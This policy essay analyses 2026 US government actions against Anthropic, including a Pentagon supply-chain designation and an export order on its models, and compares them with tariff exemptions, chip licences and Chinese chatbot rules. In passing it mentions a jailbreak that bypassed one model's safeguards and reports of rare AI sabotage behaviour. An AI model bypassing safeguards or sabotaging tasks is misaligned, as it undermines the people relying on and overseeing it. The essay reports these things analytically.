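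Lin's ruling may not be final either. The government appealed against her March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that officials were expected to appeal against the August decision too.

Meanwhile, the department has told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products. By 19 October it had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, a step that Steptoe considers necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. The department has also suggested that the ban covers some systems even when contractors aren't using them for government work, which may go beyond FASCSA. A contractor could challenge that in court, but it would be suing a customer from which it wants more contracts.

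## How safety statements become grounds for control

Much of the evidence that the Washington appeals court held against Anthropic came from the company itself. Anthropic had said openly that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority took this as a reason to doubt that Claude would work when the military needed it. Critics believe that Anthropic's warnings about its own models may similarly have encouraged officials to restrict them in June. If so, a developer that speaks candidly about safety helps officials establish what the law requires them to find before they can use a power against it.

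When a developer warns that its model can break into computer networks, officials gain evidence that the model is dangerous. Limits on the military tasks a model will do can instead be evidence that it is unreliable, at least for a customer who wants those tasks done. Anthropic has stated both warnings and limits, but it's much clearer that its limits were used against it in March than that its warnings were used against it in June.

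### Warnings about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to certain American organisations, on safety grounds. Its warning was more believable because it was giving up sales. On 10 June, Dario Amodei wrote that Mythos had demonstrated "very real risks to cyber security" that could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security (*How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, Ars Technica, 2026, republished from the Financial Times). Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use them.

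Anthropic's warnings support only part of that claim. They suggest that a hostile service could do serious harm with the models, but not that it could obtain Mythos 5 or bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The flaw that Amazon's researchers reported provided some evidence that those safeguards could be bypassed.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Sam Altman had mocked the Mythos announcement in April as "incredible marketing", comparing it to telling people, "We have built a bomb. We are about to drop it on your head." EFF opposed the order but also thought Anthropic had added to public anxiety by claiming at first that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

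The Financial Times tried to measure how much more Anthropic warns than its main rival, OpenAI. It collected official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive, and drew up lists of terms such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned". In 2026, about five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times to OpenAI's 30, "vulnerability" 128 times to its 10, and "safeguard" 121 times to its 33.

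The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how dangerous each company says its products are. Anthropic sells Mythos partly as a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, so "vulnerability" may describe what the product does well. "Safeguard" is often a reassurance. A call for regulation adds to the total even if it never mentions a particular model, and a long essay by Amodei can add a great deal. Frequency also doesn't show influence, since an official might ignore hundreds of uses of "risk" and still remember that Anthropic kept one model from the public.

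The trend also fits poorly with the critics' theory. Anthropic's use of these words had roughly halved since the same period in 2023, when nobody restricted its models. The most negative text in the collection, an April 2025 news item about rare AI behaviours such as sabotage, had roughly three times as much negative language as Amodei's June essay, and no order followed it. Models were weaker then, so the comparison isn't perfect. If the warnings did matter in June, it was probably because of what Anthropic said about Mythos rather than how often it talked about risk.

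### Whether the warnings caused the June order

Published accounts of Lutnick's letter don't mention any statement by Anthropic. The timing also supports David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak was the trigger. Officials had known about Anthropic's warnings since April and had responded by working with the company on a controlled rollout. They also reportedly approved Fable 5's release, and they changed course only after Amazon's report.

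Officials also had better evidence than press statements, because government specialists had tested the models. A company's warning should matter less to a department whose own staff have spent weeks trying to break the product than to an official who has never seen it.

If Anthropic is right that eight other models could reproduce the example of attack code, the jailbreak alone doesn't explain why officials restricted Fable 5 and not the others. Officials may have believed that the underlying model was unusually dangerous, which would make any gap in its safeguards alarming. That belief could have come from the government's tests, Anthropic's warnings or both. Officials could also have been reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its quarrel with the Pentagon.

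OpenAI used risk words about an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. They evidently didn't need a developer to warn them before they worried about its model. But OpenAI received only a request, so its case is weaker evidence about what leads officials to issue an order.

Test results could probably have led to the order without Anthropic's publicity. But the warnings may have made officials more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous result, and made the order easier to defend in public. The memoranda Commerce wrote before it sent the letter would be much better evidence than the Financial Times count. If they quote Amodei's essay or the Mythos announcement instead of a technical finding, the critics are largely right.

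### Limits and a finding of unreliability

In the Pentagon case, a court relied on what the developer had said. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, ordinary safety training met the definition, because Anthropic arranges Claude's behaviour by training it and Claude then declines to do some tasks.

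Judge Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Associated Press reports that he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

As evidence of what Anthropic did, the majority could cite the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, along with examples of refusals. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media, lists refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's client note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority gave weight to the company's concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy.

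| Evidence the majority used | What it says about reliability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude | Strong evidence for tasks the restrictions cover, weak for the rest |
| Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send updates | Little, since other developers also train and update their models |
| Claude refused some government requests | Refusals do happen, but Anthropic later resolved these |
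| Anthropic raised concerns about a sensitive operation abroad | Some reason to expect disputes, though Anthropic later said it had no objection |
| Anthropic had concerns about the "AI-first" strategy | Very little, unless the company planned to act on them |

According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic itself put into the record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

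The majority treated the danger as grave. It wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The refusals that PJ Media lists are much milder. An analyst whose model won't summarise a violent message loses time but can read the message or try another model, while a pilot who depends on a model in combat may have neither option.

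At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Rao went further, suggesting that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation, Bloomberg Government reports. Every honest developer admits its models are unpredictable. Anthropic had said so when it argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. Anthropic meant that Claude might attack the wrong target, while officials feared Claude might not act at all. The same admission can therefore be used to argue both for keeping a human in charge and for distrusting the developer.

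Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, would be easy to use in the same way. Lawfare quotes the document's comparison of Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others". The constitution also allows Claude to refuse even Anthropic's instructions if they are sufficiently unethical. Users may find that reassuring, but a general could read it as a warning that nobody can guarantee the model will obey. It isn't clear that the majority relied on this document, and the version of Claude built for national security work may behave differently.

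The majority's reading extends beyond AI safety. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it would cover a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If it does, officials could treat many ordinary contract terms as evidence of a security risk, and a supplier that writes its terms down would be easier to exclude than one that leaves them vague.

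### The think tank's brief

In November a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief urging the full appeals court not to rehear the case. According to Foretek (2026), the brief cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. The think tank appears to be the America First Policy Institute. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic before the September ruling and only one supporting the government, which was filed by Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute.

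The institute's earlier arguments suggest why it would find the warnings useful. O'Neill (2026) wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government, especially if they are developing AI with major implications for national security. On that view, the more powerful a company says its model is, the weaker its claim to restrict how the military uses it.

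The case was about unreliability, and warnings about danger don't fit it very well. A model can be powerful enough to threaten the world and still perform every task the army gives it. The warnings may show that the military has a strong interest in the technology, but they aren't evidence that Claude is more likely to fail. They could equally support Anthropic, since a developer that expects its model to cause serious harm has a better reason to limit its use.

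Thayer (2026) had made a narrower case in August in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. That argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's warnings. The November brief shows how an advocate can reuse a safety statement in a dispute that the statement's author never had in mind. It came eight months after the designation, so it can't show that officials relied on the warnings in March.

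### Speech as evidence and speech as motive

The majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, even though it drew heavily on the company's statements. Using someone's words as evidence is different from punishing them for speaking. If a pilot tells a newspaper that she won't fly in fog, her airline can take her off winter routes because it expects her to refuse them. Taking her off those routes because the interview embarrassed the chairman would be punishment.

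The distinction works reasonably well for the two limits on military use. Anthropic had refused a contract term, and officials could have learned that from the negotiations even if Amodei had never spoken in public. The distinction works less well for the company's views on the "AI-first" strategy. The majority might answer that a supplier with doubts about the strategy is more likely to refuse work later. But then any supplier that criticises the military's plans gives officials evidence against itself, and the distinction between evidence and motive offers it little reassurance.

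The majority's finding is harder to accept in full given where the department's reasons came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, they came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. That memorandum complained of Anthropic's hostility in the press, so it is difficult to see how advocacy played no part at all.

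### Reasons to disclose less

A developer can become more careful without knowing exactly why officials acted. If its lawyers think candour makes an order more likely, they will advise it to publish less.

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its own safeguards and would lose $1 billion if officials suspended the model. If it hides the flaw, there is a 40% chance that an outsider will find it and tell officials. The table uses invented numbers to show the expected loss for each choice, leaving out repair costs and the trust a company may gain by being open.

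| How often officials suspend the model when they learn of the flaw | Expected loss if the developer reports | Expected loss if it hides the flaw | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time, whoever told them | $300 million | $120 million | Hiding, by $180 million |
| 30% after a report, 60% after concealment | $300 million | $240 million | Hiding, by $60 million |
| 10% after a report, 30% after concealment | $100 million | $120 million | Reporting, by $20 million |
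| 10% after a report, 60% after concealment | $100 million | $240 million | Reporting, by $140 million |

In this example, doubling the penalty for concealment isn't enough to make reporting the better choice, because outsiders would have to find more than half of all hidden flaws. Leniency towards developers that report has a larger effect, because it reduces the loss they would otherwise take every time they report a flaw. The real chance of discovery may be above 40% for a popular model. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the flaw in Fable 5 within days of its release.

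A developer can also avoid having alarming results to publish by not running the tests that might produce them, such as whether a model can write attack code. California's reporting duties limit a company's ability to say nothing, but it can still describe its risks in vaguer language or share less with outside researchers. Other developers would then learn about shared flaws later, perhaps from attackers.

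There isn't much evidence yet that this is happening. Anthropic's use of risk words had fallen before June, so the order can't explain the decline. The company has since published its own tests of the jailbreak and told investors that it will keep speaking about AI policy. But outsiders rarely see reports that companies decide not to publish. Repeating the Financial Times count for the second half of 2026 would show whether developers had changed their tone, but not whether they had withheld test results.

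Limits on use create a different incentive. Under the majority's reading, a developer's safest course is to have none. A developer that hid its limits from the military would be in more danger than Anthropic was, because section 3252 covers covert subversion and FASCSA applies as well. Judge Henderson's dissent would have reduced the pressure to drop limits by giving suppliers a legal reason to state them openly. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

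### Protecting candour without protecting exaggeration

American courts generally won't convict someone on a confession alone, because people sometimes confess to things they haven't done. A similar rule would make sense for AI, because companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do. Officials could treat a developer's warning as a reason to test a model, but would need other evidence before restricting it.

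Such a rule fits FASCSA fairly well. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang, 2026), written on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the law defines supply-chain risk in technical and operational terms. If the Pentagon worried that Claude would refuse lawful orders, it could have given Claude and its rivals the same 1,000 military tasks. If Claude refused two and a competitor refused five, Anthropic's published limits would be a poor reason to exclude Claude from that kind of work. If Claude refused 200, the Pentagon would have a much stronger case than press statements could provide.

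Developers could help by keeping test results separate from promotion. A technical report could describe the method, the result and how other models performed, without the language of a product launch or a chief executive's essay. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon and others would make such reports easier to compare. But safety and promotion can't be separated completely. Restricting Mythos was a safety measure that also attracted attention, and the model received far more news coverage than others released this year, according to data cited by Ars Technica.

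Aviation offers a model for protecting reports of flaws. Pilots can send confidential accounts of mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. An AI rule might likewise spare a developer a penalty if it reports a flaw promptly and repairs it by a deadline. The rule would still have to allow suspension in some cases. If a developer reports that its model will help anyone make a biological weapon, officials have to be able to stop access that day, even if the developer was honest.

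The main objection is that protection would reward exaggeration. A company could frighten the public, attract customers who want the most powerful model, and then tell officials that they may not use its words against it. Protection should therefore cover specific findings that others can check, not advertisements or knowingly false claims. EFF says regulators should be "cutting through the hype, not feeding it". Requiring independent evidence would make exaggeration less harmful, because an inflated warning would lead to a test rather than an order.

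Anthropic can't reasonably ask officials to ignore its warnings, because it issues them partly to make governments act. It has asked for a government power to block dangerous models from any developer. But it can fairly object if officials test only the companies that warn them, since a rival with an equally dangerous model could then avoid scrutiny by saying nothing.

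## What other discretionary permits show about political favour

The government has publicly intervened in the launches of only two AI developers so far, too few to show whether officials treat similar companies differently for political reasons. A critic who sees favouritism in those cases may simply distrust the Trump administration. Other kinds of permits are better evidence of whether favouritism is a general tendency, because officials have granted them in far larger numbers or bargained over them in public.

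### Tariff exemptions for Chinese goods

In 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese imports. An importer could ask the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the president's trade agency, to exempt a product. Under the agency's published criteria, an exemption was more likely if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if no substitute existed outside China, or if the product was not strategically important to China. But the agency alone decided each case, whereas earlier exemptions had usually needed a vote in Congress.

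*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared these decisions with companies' political donations. Of the 52,747 applications importers had filed, the researchers used the 7,015 with complete data, all from listed companies or their subsidiaries. The agency approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. Companies in the United States give to candidates through political action committees, which collect money from staff and other people connected with the company. The researchers counted donations from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs were announced, so companies could hardly have donated to escape them.

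They then estimated how the chance of approval varied with donations and lobbying among companies of similar size, profitability and industry, with similar products.

| Difference between applications | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans higher by one standard deviation | Up 3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats higher by one standard deviation | Down 3.40 points |
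| Spending on lobbying higher by one standard deviation | Up 2.15 points |
| A substitute exists outside China | Down 3.3 points |

A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ in their giving. For a company with $10 billion in assets, it is about $60,000 in donations to Republicans or $17,500 to Democrats. An extra $60,000 to Republicans is associated with a rise in the chance of approval from 14.6% to about 18.5%. Dollar for dollar, giving to Democrats hurt an application nearly three times as much as giving to Republicans helped it.

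These effects are modest for any single application. Fotak and colleagues estimate that there would have been 94 fewer approvals without political spending. This net figure understates the distortion because approvals that Republican donors gained offset others that Democratic donors lost. An approval raised the market value of the median company by about $51 million, which was much more than the donations.

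Republican donors may have done better because they had stronger claims to an exemption. For example, China aimed its retaliatory tariffs at Republican areas, and officials may have wanted to protect companies there. The donation results still held when the researchers left out solidly Republican states, left out the industries that give most to Republicans, and accounted for the number of people each company employed. The lobbying result was weaker, and lost statistical significance when they adjusted for differences between states. Lobbyists may also help an application innocently, by telling officials something useful about a product. It's much harder to find an innocent reason why a donation to a Democrat in 2016 should count against an application in 2019.

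The design still can't rule out every other explanation. Nobody observed officials checking donations, and companies that favour one party may differ in ways the data don't capture, such as how well they argue their case. The sample covers 13% of the applications and leaves out private companies that don't belong to a listed group.

Another of the paper's results looks wrong. It reports that officials virtually never approved products on a list of China's strategic industries, and it calls this the most important factor in the decisions. But its table of averages implies that they approved about 23% of applications for those products, compared with 9% of the rest. This casts doubt on the claim that the published criteria mattered most. It casts less doubt on the donation results, which are much the same when the researchers leave the criteria out.

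All of these decisions came from one administration. Fotak and colleagues say in a Cato Institute brief that they are only now obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions processed under President Biden. Earlier work they cite suggests that rewarding friends is not peculiar to Trump. One American study of government contracts found that companies connected to the winning party gained an average of $270 million, while those connected to the losing party lost $77 million. In South Korea, a new president's network won contracts on favourable terms. There is much less evidence that officials punish a rival party's donors, and Fotak and colleagues believe they are the first to document it.

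They also found that companies that had donated to Trump's inauguration were approved no more often than others, which counts against the idea that personal loyalty to the president decided the cases. However, companies that hired lobbyists with past or future jobs in his administration were approved more often.

A tariff exemption covered every company that imported the same product, so an official who used one to reward a friend also helped the friend's competitors. A decision about an AI model is better suited to favouritism because it can apply to one developer alone.

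### Steel and aluminium

From 2018, the Commerce Department ran a separate exemption process for steel and aluminium tariffs. When Fotak and colleagues repeated their analysis on 14,671 of those requests, they found no link between approval and lobbying or donations to either party. The decisions appeared to follow the published criteria, such as whether an American producer could supply a substitute.

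This is the best evidence against the view that discretion always leads to favouritism. The president was the same, and the tariffs dated from the same year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles is-informed letters, decided thousands of requests without any visible regard for donations.

The researchers attribute the difference to greater transparency and oversight by an inspector general. Commerce posted each request online, domestic producers could object, and the importer could reply. But the researchers also found applications and decision letters from the China programme online, so publication alone can't explain the difference. The objectors may have mattered more, because an official who did a favour for an importer risked angering an American steelmaker with political friends. Commerce also approved almost 89% of the requests, so there were few refusals it could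 have used as punishment. With only two programmes to compare, nobody can say which difference was decisive.

*Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence in the Section 232* (2019), a memorandum from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes problems in the steel process. Auditors found no official record of what officials and interested companies discussed in more than 100 meetings and calls. Officials reconsidered several approved requests because an objector asked them to, although the rules allowed no appeal, but the auditors found no evidence that they reversed any of those approvals. Officials also changed a review criterion within days of hearing from an objector, apparently without consulting the importers it would affect.

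A company with good access could therefore have gained an advantage without donating anything, and a study of donations would not detect it. Officials may also have favoured steel from friendly countries. The finding rules out a strong link with party donations, but not other kinds of political favour.

The Commerce Department stopped handling exemption requests on 10 February 2025, after two presidential proclamations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum*. Companies can now ask the department to add competing imports to the tariff list. Bloomberg Law's *Steel Importers Battle Their Competitors for Tariff Relief* reports that in one round the department granted virtually all such requests, covering 407 product categories. Officials who grant nearly every request aren't choosing favourites among the applicants, but the importers who had to pay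 the tariffs found it hard to influence decisions by objecting.

Like the steelmakers, AI developers could object when a rival gets easier treatment. But they would first need to know about it, and they would have commercial reasons to exaggerate the danger of the rival's model.

### Chip licences with a price

Chip export licences resemble the June order more closely than tariff exemptions do, because the same bureau grants them under the same law. Officials have also openly asked for something in return for them. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, as part of a deal to secure export licences. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, attributed the news to a person familiar with the agreement, and Trump confirmed it the next day.

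The payment is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a licence. If a chip would strengthen China's army, giving the US Treasury a share of the price doesn't make it less dangerous. If it wouldn't, the government has no security reason to hold up the sale. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the deal suggested export decisions now followed "political whim and personalist politics". An analyst in the same article offered a milder explanation, that officials had already decided to allow the sales and saw a chance to raise revenue.

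The deal's legal basis was doubtful. Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." As TechTarget notes, the government may charge fees to cover the cost of permits, but 15% of sales is hard to present as a processing fee. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House was still working out whether the deal was legal days after announcing it. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, also questioned its legal basis.

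Nvidia and AMD were the obvious companies to challenge the payment in court, but they had little reason to, because keeping 85% of the revenue from a sale is better than losing the sale. A company that has paid to get past a restriction is unlikely to sue, even if the charge is unlawful.

In December 2025 Trump changed the terms, saying that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* reports that officials would collect the money as an import tax when the chips came from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, before going on to China. The government may tax imports, so this route avoids the most obvious constitutional objection. But Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*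 (2026) explains that the proclamation that followed in January applies the tariff to covered chips meant for customers outside the United States. A judge could reasonably ask whether the tariff is an export tax collected at a different point.

Within four months, the government's share had risen from 15% to 25%, and the best chip Nvidia could sell to China was almost six times as powerful as before. The government seems to have charged more for a more valuable permit. The administration defends this as an attempt at compromise. Officials thought that selling China no American chips would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, but they still refused to release Nvidia's newest designs.

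The arrangement has since become more regular. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review and published its conditions. For example, a company may sell China no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Later applicants can learn much more from this rule than Anthropic could from its letter in June. But officials still choose the buyers and the pace of approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

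The permits have been worth less than Nvidia hoped, because China's government also has a say. In July, deliveries were still negligible even though Washington had licensed more buyers, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no public reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

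The episode is weak evidence that officials favour one company over another. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months and met Trump shortly before the December decision, but Trump said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. The episode is much stronger evidence that officials will bargain over a security permit. AI developers could face similar bargaining, and might offer services instead of money. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research, made when it got its models back, may be an early example.

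### China's approval of chatbots

Chinese developers need official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, and require services to uphold "core socialist values".

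A technical standard issued in 2024 turned this into a test. The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from blocking every question that mentions politics.

Chinese chatbots commonly deflect questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A developer that trains its model to avoid the subject is following a fairly clear rule, so this isn't good evidence of developer capture. The developer may still have to guess where criticism of a policy becomes an attack on the state. China's published test is in some ways more predictable than the secret American framework, but this mostly helps developers censor what the state wants censored.

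China's campaign against its large technology companies in 2020 and 2021 involved much more discretion. In October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Ten days later the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. Ma largely withdrew from public life, and in April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion).

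The timing suggests retaliation, but regulators also had real concerns. Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while putting up little of its own money, and Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites. The authorities also acted against other large companies whose founders had made no such speech. As in Anthropic's case, an official could have had a sound reason to act and a political reason for the timing.

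Ant had no independent court to turn to, whereas in the United States Anthropic won an injunction against one of its designations within weeks. An American executive who criticises the government therefore runs a much smaller risk than Ma did, at least when officials use a power that a court can review quickly.

### Too few developers for statistics

| Permit | Applicants | What is at stake | Courts |
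|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff exemptions for Chinese goods | Thousands of companies | About $51 million for one approval | Independent, but loose criteria make a refusal hard to contest |
| Steel and aluminium exemptions | Many importers, often with a domestic opponent | The tariff on one product | Independent, with no formal appeal inside the department |
| Chip licences for China | A few chip designers | $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter | Independent, but companies that pay have little reason to sue |
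| Chinese chatbot approvals | Hundreds of services | Access to the home market | Not independent of the Communist Party |
| US frontier model releases | A handful of developers | Possibly billions of dollars | Independent, but often slower than the decision |

The tariff study could detect a difference of four percentage points because it compared thousands of decisions. By a standard calculation, a researcher studying AI approvals would need about 1,400 decisions about politically favoured companies, and as many about the rest, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 14.6% to 18.5%. If frontier developers released 30 major models a year between them, and each model required one decision, collecting that many would take more than 90 years.

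Gross favouritism would show up much sooner. If officials cleared 90% of favoured developers' models on time and only 50% of the others', about 17 decisions in each group would be enough to reveal the difference. But the releases would have to be comparable, and a developer that officials dislike may also have a more dangerous model.

Having few frontier developers makes individual decisions easier to scrutinise. An importer denied an exemption for a furniture part rarely makes the news, and its case looks like thousands of others. When a frontier model is held back, customers notice, and the developer can afford good lawyers. But to examine a case closely, outsiders need to know that officials intervened and what they asked for, and the confidential review framework lets officials and the developer keep both secret.

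## From a dependent developer to concentrated power

When officials play favourites with tariff exemptions, they mostly harm importers and their customers. Favouritism towards an AI developer could harm many more people if the developer, in return, gave officials a capability to use against their opponents.

Concentrated power is control over a decisive capability by a few people whom nobody can remove or overrule. A capability is decisive if it lets its holders get their way against those who would normally stop them. A defence minister commands an army but doesn't hold concentrated power, because the head of government can dismiss the minister and a court can declare an order unlawful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail, so showing that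 someone controls a powerful model is not enough.

Officials with leverage over developers could choose who gets early access to a model, attach secret conditions to its output, favour one developer over its rivals, or obtain AI that carries out orders human staff would refuse.

### Early access for allies

To help its allies through early access to a new model, an administration would first need a developer that lets officials decide who receives the model before the public. Officials would then give allies early access and deny it to opponents. The allies would have to gain something important before everyone else got the model, and the opponents would have to be unable to reverse the decision in time.

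Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines the Republican National Committee getting a model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. No report suggests that either party has received such access. The advantage would depend on what the model did better than earlier ones. A 30-day head start would hardly matter if the model wrote slightly better fundraising emails. But if it found weaknesses in campaign software that older models had missed, the party with access could repair its systems while the other stayed exposed to hackers until the vote.

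Some evidence suggests that officials already influence who gets early access. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the "trusted partner" programme as highly sought after in corporate America and reports confusion about how the programme works.

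The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic appears to have complied in the case of Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's Astra before release. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a fuller Greek account of the same report, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding the models and risking the White House's displeasure.

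Officials can thus influence who gets a model without issuing an order. The official's reason is plausible, and none of this shows that officials have used early access to help a political ally. An excluded party could sue under the First Amendment, but only if it learned of the exclusion. It could also buy a comparable model from another developer, unless officials controlled early access to that one too.

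### Secret conditions on what a model says

Conner gives another hypothetical example, in which officials secretly demand changes to a model's political content before its release. If the developer agreed and told nobody, millions of people would get slanted answers without knowing why.

He points to officials' attempts to punish their critics and to an executive order against "woke AI". The order requires AI systems used in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes these as good requirements that Congress could refine and put into law. The order is public and covers only what the government uses, so it is poor evidence of secret demands about what everyone else uses. But if a developer trains one model for all its customers, any change it makes to satisfy the government will also reach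 the public. Officials also have plenty of room to decide what counts as "ideologically neutral".

Besides the constitutional rules against coercing speech, the main safeguard is that outsiders can test a public model. Researchers could ask it matched questions about two political parties. If it criticised one party in 60% of its answers and the other in 50%, about 390 questions on each would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they didn't know who had asked for the slant. An instruction that took effect only in rare circumstances, such as the week of an election, would be much harder to detect.

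### A favoured developer

Officials could also delay one company's model or exclude the company from contracts. A rival would win some of that company's customers and spend the extra revenue on training a better model. If the rival's lead kept growing, it could end up far ahead of all other suppliers and dependent on officials' favour.

Whether a short delay could have such a large effect depends on how AI progresses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if growth is super-exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same growth path. If officials put a developer three months behind its rival, and the output of both developers' AI systems doubles every 12 months, the rival is about 19% ahead. The same three-month gap puts the rival about 41% ahead once doubling takes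 six months, and gives it twice the output once doubling takes three.

Duffy writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that when OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon in February, it claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic had sought and more. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* that the government accepted termination conditions from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. If both accounts are right, officials treated OpenAI better than Anthropic over similar terms.

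They are weaker evidence that officials are creating a monopoly. The Pentagon spread its classified work across eight companies. Investors gave Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in November despite its disputes with the government, so private capital is a safeguard. Antitrust law is another, though an administration that favoured a developer would also decide whether to bring a federal case against it.

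A government could concentrate development much further by controlling chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers selling the most advanced chips first to a single partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It acknowledges that this could cut the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government project with a monopoly on the computing power needed for frontier training could in effect ban such training elsewhere, without nationalising any company.

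### Orders that staff would refuse

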